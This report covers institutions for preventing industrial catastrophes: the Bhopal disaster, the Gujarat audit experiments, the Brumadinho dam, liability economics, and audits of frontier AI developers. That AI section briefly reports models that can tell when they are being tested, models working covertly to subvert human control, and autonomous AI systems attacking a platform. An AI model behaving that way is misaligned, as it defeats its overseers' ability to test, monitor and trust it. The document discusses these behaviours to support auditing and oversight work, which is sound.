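# Institutional tools for preventing large accidents with dangerous technologies

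## What counts as an accident and why large ones happen

Some technologies, such as chemical plants, nuclear reactors and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, can kill thousands of people when they fail. Many researchers and governments worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will join them. Societies have built institutions to prevent such failures, such as inspectorates, liability law, reporting duties, technical codes and agreements between states. Most of these institutions rest on the assumption that the people who run the technology also want to avoid disaster.

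In this report, an *accident* is harm that none of the people responsible for the technology intended, even if they were careless or reckless. An *attack* is harm that someone caused on purpose. The *operator* is the company, laboratory or agency that runs the hazardous technology.

Recklessness counts as a source of accidents here because the distinction is based on prevention rather than blame. Most people would blame a reckless manager, who sees a danger and goes ahead anyway, more than a careless one who overlooks it. But the reckless manager gains nothing from an explosion. He is saving money on maintenance and hoping for the best, so a fine, an inspection or a cheaper safety valve can change what he does. An attacker wants the explosion and, unlike corrosion, will study the defences and go round them. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since a reckless operator may hide things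 from inspectors much as an enemy would, and a saboteur who means only to spoil a batch fits neither category well.

### Error and terror

The British astronomer Martin Rees drew much the same line in his book *Our Final Hour*, where he called the two dangers "error" and "terror". He later bet publicly that one instance of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would kill or injure a million people within six months. By bioerror he meant something with the same effect as a terror attack that "rises from inadvertence rather than evil intent" (quoted in Ostertag, *All We Have Is Each Other*). The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Covid-19 caused many millions of casualties, but the terms of the bet excluded natural pandemics. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), which the two men wrote together, explains that they put off settling because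 they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres built on Rees's distinction. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) distinguishes error from terror solely by the intentions behind a catastrophe, regardless of its size. Torres then argued that error could become the greater danger once many people hold powerful tools, and *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical planet of 10 billion people, of whom only 500 have access to a "doomsday button". Nobody wants to press it, but each of the 500 has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them presses it in a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. The civilisation therefore has a better than 99 percent chance of destroying itself within ten years.

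If n holders each have a chance p of slipping, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this depends almost entirely on n times p, the expected number of slips, which is five in Torres's example. To reduce the ten-year risk to 1 percent without removing any buttons, each holder's chance of a slip would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50,000.

The 1 percent is an invented figure, and the arithmetic alone does not show that error is a greater danger than terrorism, because handing out more buttons increases the number of people who would press one deliberately as well as the number who might press one by mistake. The comparison also depends on a typical holder being more likely to make a mistake than to want the catastrophe. Torres gives several reasons to believe this. Most terrorists and nearly all states have aims that require the world to survive; the Irish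 Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. People who do want a catastrophe can also cause one by mistake, for example if a doomsday cult's pathogen escapes before the cult plans to release it. And Torres sees no connection between moral character and the ability to avoid errors, so making people kinder would not make them more careful. Professionals also make mistakes. A laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu.

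The premise is probably right for most hazardous technology in use today. The argument is weaker in assuming that n and p are fixed, since both can change.

People with access to the equipment may still be unable to make something dangerous with it. Tucker's *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* reports the sceptics' point that building a whole viral genome takes several kinds of expertise, including "tacit knowledge" that people learn at the bench and cannot get from instructions. Pinker similarly objected to Rees that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. The need for skill shrinks n for error as well as for terror, though perhaps by less for error, because an attacker has to carry out a long plan, while an accident can result from a single mistake. The skill barrier may also fall. Rees noted that the cost of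 sequencing a human genome had dropped from $3 billion for the first project to under $1,000, and that biohacking was growing as a hobby.

Competence can also change. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to civil aviation, where fatal accidents have declined for decades, and to nuclear power, whose record is far better than its early critics expected. It credits several layers of backup in the equipment, procedures and training. It also credits the small number of technically competent organisations running the systems, which makes them easy to monitor and lets lessons spread. Aviation became safer with ordinary human pilots, whereas Torres looked for remedies mainly in individuals, even suggesting drugs or genetic changes to make people kinder and cleverer.

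This objection answers Torres only in part, because the same conditions that lowered the error rate, p, also kept the number of people, n, small. Nobody has shown that hundreds of millions of hobbyists could be brought to airline standards. The objection does show that the error rate depends on how people organise the work, and therefore on institutions. Torres (2023) moved some way towards this view in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, asking who would be most responsible for a catastrophe as well as the older question of who might want one or cause one by accident.

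### Bhopal, 1984

The button is also misleading because it suggests that an accident comes from one person making one mistake. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), a special issue of *Loss Prevention Bulletin* from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, observes that few major accidents, if any, come from a single act. The Bhopal disaster is the worst industrial accident on record.

The American Union Carbide Corporation owned 50.9 percent of Union Carbide India Limited, which made pesticide at a plant near the old town of Bhopal. One of the intermediate chemicals was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that boils at 39°C, gives off a poisonous vapour heavier than air, and reacts violently with water. In late 1984 a single tank held about 40 tonnes of it.

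In *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, Bloch and Vaughen (2024) trace how the danger built up through a series of decisions, each made for a reason. Union Carbide's design standard called for stainless steel wherever MIC might go. To save money, the engineers at Bhopal made the tank's vent pipes and valves of carbon steel, which rusts. This was defensible at the time, because a constant stream of nitrogen through the vents kept moist air out. But the pumps that moved MIC out of the tank were unreliable and leaked, and in February 1982 a failed seal put sixteen workers in hospital. The staff stopped using the pumps and pushed the liquid out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build up that pressure, they had to close the vent valve, which stopped the stream of nitrogen through the vents. Moist air got in and the pipes rusted. Rust makes MIC set into a solid, which clogged the pipes and stopped the valves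 from closing tightly. To clear the pipes, the staff routinely washed them out with water, even though they were connected to MIC, which must never touch water.

Meanwhile the plant was losing money. It ran at a quarter of its capacity, and the company cut staff, maintenance and training before deciding to close it by 31 December 1984. Experienced people left, and operators without full training on the MIC unit replaced them. The written procedure for washing required maintenance workers to insert a slip blind, a metal plate that blocks the pipe, to keep water from running back to the tank. By then there was no maintenance crew on the shift. Handling the blinds was also dangerous. A worker had died while removing one in December 1981, and the company had blamed him for misusing his air mask.

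On 30 November and 1 December operators tried to pressurise tank 610 and failed, most likely because its vent valve no longer sealed. On the evening of 2 December a supervisor reportedly told an operator to wash out a pipe with a hose. About a tonne of water reached the MIC. At around 11 pm an operator noticed that the pressure had risen, though it was still within the tank's working range. Shortly after midnight the reaction between the water and the MIC ran out of control, the relief valve opened, and gas escaped over the city for about two hours while people slept. Loss Prevention Bulletin puts the release at 28 to 30 tons; other accounts put it above 40.

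The plant had equipment meant to stop or at least limit this. Union Carbide's investigators and the Indian government's disagreed about much, but agreed that the equipment had been out of action or ineffective.

| Safeguard | Purpose | State on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Slip blind | Keep wash water away from the tank | Not in place |
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C, so that any reaction starts slowly | Off since June, coolant removed |
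| Temperature alarm | Warn the control room | Useless, since it had sounded constantly after the refrigeration stopped |
| Vent gas scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | Idle; partly restarted during the release |
| Flare tower | Burn off the remaining gas | Out of service, a section of pipe missing |
| Water curtain | Catch gas in the open air | Too low to reach the outlet |

Union Carbide's own 1985 report, quoted on the campaign page *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, says that the tank was at 15 to 20°C and that a colder tank would have allowed considerably more time for corrective action. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) adds that the tank was over 80 percent full, against a design limit of half. Macleod judges that working safety systems would have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe, however the water got in.

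Many residents ran out of their houses into the cloud. An estimated 3,800 people died immediately, and in a 2006 affidavit the Indian government reported 15,248 dead and 554,895 injured.

How the water got in is still in dispute. The official Indian report blamed the washing of a filter more than a hundred metres away. Bloch thinks that operators were trying to clean the leaking vent valve directly above the tank, which would explain why they were using water there. Union Carbide's consultants blamed a disgruntled employee with a hose, a possibility the company had hinted at early on. *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said the act could have been deliberate but also said, "I can't impute malice here at all." Bloch's account fits the plant's known problems better than sabotage does.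 Whatever let the water in, it was managers who had the refrigeration switched off in June and the flare taken apart, for ordinary reasons. In 2010 an Indian court convicted eight former executives of causing death by negligence. The sociologist Charles Perrow has argued more broadly that complex systems make such disasters normal.

### What good intentions leave open

The people who ran the Bhopal plant had nothing to gain from the gas cloud and meant no harm, but that still left three gaps.

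Most of the harm at Bhopal fell on outsiders. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the immediate deaths were mostly in the poor settlement next to the plant. The company saved money on steel, coolant and maintenance staff, while the people who carried the risk had no say in those cuts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as the usual pattern with new technology, where benefits tend to be immediate and private and harms delayed and collective. The settlement did not correct the imbalance. Union Carbide settled for $470 million, an average of about $818 for each confirmed victim, and its share price rose 7 percent on the news. An operator that bears so little of the harm can spend too little on safety even if it sincerely cares about it.

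The operator also knew more about the plant's dangers than anyone who could object. A Union Carbide safety audit in May 1982 had warned of possible toxic releases from the MIC unit and storage area. According to the process-safety analysis *Rethinking Bhopal*, an internal report in September 1984 on the company's sister plant in West Virginia described the hazard of a runaway reaction in an MIC tank. The plant's neighbours had none of this information. HSE, the British safety regulator, records in its case summary *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* that hospitals did not know that night which gas they were dealing with or what its effects were. Macleod thinks a wet cloth over the mouth and nose might have saved many lives, if people had also known to stay indoors or to flee across the wind.

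Ignorance was only part of the problem. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, warned repeatedly in print that the factory was dangerous. Broughton writes that the local government also knew of safety problems but feared losing a large employer. Knowledge inside a company does not always reach the workers who need it, and those on shift that night probably did not understand what water would do to MIC.

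Finally, disasters are too rare for an operator to learn from its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-kept plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic release each year, and that cuts in maintenance raise this to 1 in 1,000. A manager who makes the cuts and stays ten years has a 99 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe. The manager sees the savings in the accounts every year, and can easily take each quiet year as evidence that the cuts were harmless, even though the risk has risen tenfold. Macleod makes the same point about judging senior executives by their safety figures, writing that major accidents are "too rare to be a meaningful measure". Smaller events are common enough to learn from, and Bhopal had many, including leaks of MIC, phosgene and chlorine in the years before 1984. But an operator learns from them only if someone treats a small leak as a warning that a large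 one could happen.

Four kinds of institution are meant to close these gaps. An *audit* is a structured check against a stated standard, done by someone other than the people being checked and ending in a reported finding. It shows some of what the operator knows to someone who can object. An *accountability regime* makes an identified person or organisation answer for harm or unsafe conduct through damages, fines, loss of licence or prosecution, so that harm to outsiders also has consequences for the operator. A *disclosure requirement* is a duty to give specified safety information to the public, a regulator or other operators. It reduces outsiders' ignorance, and where it covers *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, it lets operators learn from them before a disaster happens. A *negotiated standard* is a safety rule that companies, scientists or states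 work out among themselves and then have to follow. It can apply the lessons of a catastrophe at one plant to all the plants that have never had one.

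## Audits and inspections

An audit examines an organisation's practices as well as its equipment, usually before anything has gone wrong, and its findings have no force until somebody acts on them. People often use the word "audit" loosely for other checks. In an *inspection*, an official looks at the state of a site on a particular day and has the legal power to order changes or start a prosecution. A *product test* measures one object, such as a relief valve or an AI model, under set conditions, and gives little information about the organisation that will use the object. An *accident investigation* starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes, as investigators did after Bhopal.

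An auditor may work for the company being audited, as did the team that warned Union Carbide about the Bhopal plant in 1982. An Environmental Protection Agency rule requires operators of hazardous chemical plants in the United States to check their own compliance every three years, and nuclear operators review one another's reactors. In a *third-party audit*, the auditor is neither the operator nor the regulator. The best evidence on auditing is about third-party audits, as is most of the current debate about auditing AI.

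### The steps of an audit

An audit scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how the steps work together and how each can fail. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with high pollution potential. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines how the scheme worked in practice.

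An audit's scope defines what the auditor will look at. In Gujarat that was mainly waste water and boiler-stack smoke, so even a flawless audit would have missed rusted valves like those at Bhopal. The auditor also needs a standard to compare the plant with. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, such as 150 parts per million for suspended particles in smoke. Standards for preventing rare disasters are seldom numerical, and an auditor who has to judge whether a company's safety management is "adequate" has more room to be generous.

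The auditors had access for three visits a year of about a day each, so they saw only a sample of operations. If a plant breaks its limits on ten random days in a year, three randomly timed visits have only an 8 percent chance of falling on any of them. A plant that knows the dates in advance can reduce that chance to nearly zero. Such audits detect persistent violations much more easily than occasional ones.

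The auditor sent a standard report of the findings to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, by 15 February of the following year, so a reading from January could be thirteen months old when it arrived. The board was supposed to follow up, and it had the legal power to close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. But its staff thought the audits too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them.

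### The price of a clean report

Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs an operator $2 million and that the penalty for breaking it is $10 million. An operator that cares only about money will comply if the chance of detection is above 20 percent, because the expected penalty then exceeds the cost of compliance. This threshold is the cost of compliance divided by the penalty, so a regulator can induce compliance by raising either the chance of detection or the fine.

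"Detection" here has to include every step between the violation and the fine. Suppose an auditor comes every year and notices the violation 80 percent of the time, half of the auditors who notice it report it, and the regulator imposes the penalty in 40 percent of reported cases. The chance of a fine is then 16 percent, and this operator will keep breaking the rule despite the annual audits. Extra visits would not help much if the same auditors keep quiet and the regulator still does nothing.

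By the same calculation, an operator should be willing to pay up to $2 million for a false audit report if a truthful one would certainly bring the penalty, because the false report saves it the cost of compliance. This incentive can influence auditors even without a bribe, since an operator that chooses its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year, and the auditors know this.

Real operators are less calculating. Many follow the rules because they do not want an explosion. Some break them because they have not noticed a problem, and for them an audit serves as free advice. The calculation matters most for operators who pay for compliance every year while the accident never seems to happen.

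### Evidence from field studies

Gujarat's rules already contained sensible safeguards. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, the team had to renew its certificate every two years, and an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three consecutive years. But each plant chose and paid its auditor. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees, roughly $500. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the samples.

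The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under different audit rules for 2009 and 2010. A lottery assigned auditors to these plants, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. After a random 20 percent of visits, a second team of experts repeated the readings, typically within about six days. In the second year pay also depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate. If an auditor invented the figures on all three visits to a plant, there was about a 49 percent chance that a second team would check at least one of those visits. If the auditor did this at ten plants, the chance was over 99 percent.

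Under the old rules, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for particles in smoke were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. The second teams found that the true share was only 19 percent. Under the new rules, auditors put 39 percent of readings in that range, when the true share was 14 percent. The reform therefore cut the suspicious excess by slightly more than half, from 54 percentage points to 25.

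The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, organic waste in their water averaged about 150 milligrams per litre, compared with 300 for plants under the old rules. Particles in their smoke averaged under 200 parts per million, compared with over 250, but still exceeded the limit. The data showed no significant rise in spending on pollution control, though the cost figures were rough. Many plants already owned treatment equipment and reportedly left it idle because polluting was cheaper than running it. This is encouraging for accident prevention, because Bhopal's refrigeration unit was also a safeguard that the plant already had but had switched off.

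The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the work all at once, so it cannot show which change had the largest effect. It covered only small and medium plants, and the researchers suspected that false reporting was less of a problem at large ones. Around 30 percent of plants in both groups never submitted a report, and most of these plants went unpunished. The findings also may not apply to catastrophic releases, because it is harder to check an estimate of their probability than to measure smoke a second time.

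In a second experiment, retired staff of the pollution board carried out extra inspections at a random half of a larger sample of 961 plants. Those plants received an average of 3.14 inspections a year, against 1.39 for the others. The board cited them for violations more than twice as often and sent them more threats of closure. But it hardly increased the costly penalties, and pollution fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. This analysis was preliminary, but it fits the calculations above. The extra visits made the board more likely to see a violation, but the plants had little reason to fear a costly penalty if it did.

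American workplace inspections appear to have done more. In California, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used data from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 firms in dangerous industries that state safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, with no detectable loss of sales, jobs or creditworthiness. CLEAR's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review by the US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, rates the causal evidence as only moderate. Levine, Toffel and Johnson did not have the list from which the inspectors had drawn the firms, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The groups could still have differed in ways other than the inspection.

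The same three economists later studied a real lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which of the country's most injury-prone workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three. About 80 percent of the selected workplaces were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection was about 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries. Each inspection cost roughly $3,400, so if the effect is real, OSHA spent a little over $4,000 for each serious injury it prevented. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time even if inspections did nothing.

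The smaller number is more reliable because it comes from a proper control group and a much larger sample. It may be somewhat too low, since a quarter of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery were inspected within three years anyway. The two studies also counted different things, with the Californian one using all compensation claims and the federal one only injuries that kept people off work. The effect on ordinary serious injuries seems to be a few percent. None of these studies could have detected an effect on catastrophes, which are very rare even among thousands of workplaces.

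### Brumadinho, 2019

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. Many of them worked for Vale, which owned the mine and had its canteen and offices below the dam. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had certified the dam as stable twice in 2018, most recently in September.

Dams of this type rest partly on the waste behind them. This waste can stand for decades and then suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction. A dam's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018 one of the engineers wrote to colleagues that, strictly speaking, they could not sign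 the declaration of stability, but the firm signed it. According to Brazilian prosecutors, another consultancy had earlier insisted on the higher figure and lost the job, and TÜV SÜD had other contracts with Vale to protect. Both companies have contested the criminal charges.

If the prosecutors are right, the dam's certification failed in the same way as audits in the old Gujarat market. The operator chose and paid the firm that certified the dam, and the firm certified it even though the true figure missed the required threshold. The auditors had the access they needed and did the calculation, but they did not report the result honestly, so no follow-up took place. An honest report would at least have given Vale's managers a reason to move the canteen.

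The audit at Brumadinho was also harder to check than those in Gujarat. An expert panel that investigated for Vale's lawyers concluded that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress before it failed, so a second team walking along it a week after the audit would have seen nothing wrong. A back-check would have required another engineer to redo the calculation. That is possible, and costs little compared with the damage from a collapse. But it checks the auditor only against the best available model of the dam, whereas the second teams in Gujarat could measure the smoke directly.

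### Auditing AI developers

Outside checks on the most capable AI models began as product tests, in which an evaluator received a nearly finished model shortly before release and tried to find out what harm it could do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests are too narrow and come too late. Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, notes that a company often uses a model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that the model is safe. Apollo's example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI,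 the developer of ChatGPT. The problem arose much earlier in development, and no test of the final version could have caught it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to audit the whole company instead. Auditors would check what a frontier AI developer says about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The paper grades such audits by how much confidence they can support:

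| Assurance level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
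| 3 | Risks across all relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The top level is very demanding. In Gujarat, the deception consisted of made-up numbers about smoke and water, and it took a second team with sampling equipment to expose it. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that would carry out AI audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in auditing as well as experience of it. The paper acknowledges, however, that the two upper levels need research before anyone can sell them.

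StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July, which requires major frontier AI developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. In September, California's governor signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, sets standards for their independence, and bars anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit.

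Illinois has required audits while the standards for them are still being written elsewhere. The Transparency Coalition considers a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to be the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan. Judging whether the plan was good enough, which was the question that mattered at Brumadinho, is much harder without an agreed standard.

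### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive such access. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations. The terms vary considerably, as three of the projects show.

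| Assessor and host | People and time | Subject | What the host can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
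| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an independent assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. At the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk.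 Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

METR's review gives outsiders more assurance than a company's own word, but less than most readers would expect from an audit, because outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

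OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to others,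 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees matter to an audit because a company's documents contain only what it decided to write down. Workers at Bhopal could have told an auditor which valves leaked and which alarm everyone ignored, but few would probably have said so with head office staff in the room.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects because OpenAI chose to run them and the partners are credible, but he concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem right. He also says that one of the four projects looks a lot like contract work. In that project, the company Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

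### Old findings, narrow scope and captured auditors

Audits go out of date. The Union Carbide team that visited Bhopal in May 1982 could not have reported that the refrigeration was off, because managers did not switch it off until June 1984. Findings about AI go out of date faster, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, such a company can make as much progress between yearly audits of the kind Illinois requires as it used to make in about two years.

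The proposed remedy is to attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when its assumptions no longer hold, and to add a new review after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change fastest, and auditors would periodically review slower-changing matters such as management. This is clearly better than a fixed yearly audit, but it depends on the auditor being told about changes. If a company alters its monitoring and tells no one, the old finding will still appear valid.

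A wider scope is harder to recommend without reservation. Testing one model misses the company around it, and the assessors at OpenAI will each see only part of it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover computing hardware and governance as well as software. METR took a step in that direction with a pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Gujarat's auditors became more honest partly because their task was narrow and numerical, so a second team could prove them wrong. It is much harder to disprove an overall view of a large company that a few people formed in eleven weeks. It may therefore be sensible to start with specific claims that a second team can recheck, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and to widen the scope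 as standards appear.

*Capture*, in which auditors come to serve the company they check, is the most serious of these problems because a captured auditor can spoil an audit of any scope or frequency. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

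METR's published work counts against the charge that it tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. In a review of a risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from one of its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about use of the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. An honest auditor would behave this way, but one example is not enough to show that METR is independent, and the criticism was easier for Anthropic to accept because METR agreed with its conclusion.

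The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR lacks those supervisors' legal powers and has access only with the company's permission.

Of the ties between auditors and the companies they audit, reformers know best how to remove the financial ones. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, when it announced this arrangement, also said pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment supports that view more directly than anything in the AI literature. Brundage and colleagues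 also propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the US board that oversees accounting firms.

Even unpaid assessors can want to be invited back. Transluce hopes to do a second, deeper assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, on terms not yet agreed, which gives it some reason to avoid giving offence. Pooled funding would not change this, because assessors also need access, which is scarce and controlled by the developer. Random assignment would help, but very few teams can assess a frontier AI developer, whereas the Gujarat experiment had more willing auditors than places. Back-checks would require showing a second team the same secrets. A less demanding substitute would be for an oversight body to read the unredacted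 files and redo part of the analysis, much as a second engineer checks the calculations for a dam.

The Illinois law at least requires developers to have an auditor. If developers still choose and pay their auditors, the old Gujarat scheme is the best available evidence of how reliable the audit reports will be.

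## Liability, insurance and personal responsibility

An audit can show that a dam is unsafe, but the finding changes little unless someone stands to lose by ignoring it. Accountability regimes create that risk in several ways, each putting pressure on different people.

Under *negligence*, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, while *strict liability* makes it pay for any harm it caused, however careful it was. As an example of strict liability, the law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that people harmed by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite or a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger do not have to prove carelessness. Under both rules, the money comes from the company's owners, usually years after the accident and only if the victims sue.

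*Compulsory insurance* turns the distant prospect of paying damages into a yearly premium, which managers will notice even if they never think about disasters. It also brings in an insurer whose own money is at stake. Losing a *licence* stops future profits, so the threat can influence even a company with little money. *Individual criminal responsibility* reaches the managers who make the decisions. A manager who has changed jobs loses nothing when the old employer pays damages, but can still go to prison. Regulators and prosecutors can often withdraw a licence or bring criminal charges over unsafe conduct before it hurts anyone.

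### Harm larger than the company

The standard explanation of why damages fail to prevent catastrophes comes from the economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay everything a court orders it to pay. Let x be the company's yearly spending on care, p(x) the yearly chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best at the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

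x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a company with assets y smaller than h can never lose more than y. If it cares only about its expected costs, it minimises

x + p(x)y

Society is best served if the company spends on care until one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. The company stops earlier, when one more dollar would still prevent h/y dollars of expected harm, where h is the possible harm and y is the company's assets. If the possible harm is ten times its assets, the company skips every precaution that prevents less than ten dollars of expected harm per dollar spent.

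Suppose a precaution costing $20 million a year halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of $100 billion in harm. It saves society $50 million a year in expectation. But a company with $10 billion in assets saves only $5 million, because it couldn't pay the other $90 billion, so it declines the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $40 billion in assets.

Negligence gives a stronger incentive. If the courts treat this precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing after an accident, so the precaution removes all of its expected liability instead of half. The break-even point falls to $20 billion, so a company with $30 billion would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. The company with $10 billion would decline it under both. The disadvantages of negligence are that a court has to know which precautions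 were reasonable and that a careful company pays nothing for the risk that remains.

Limited assets can also lead a company to enter a business it should stay out of. Even with the precaution, the activity in this example costs society $70 million a year: $20 million for the precaution and $50 million in remaining expected harm. A company with $10 billion that skips the precaution expects to lose only $10 million a year, so it will go ahead for a profit of $30 million.

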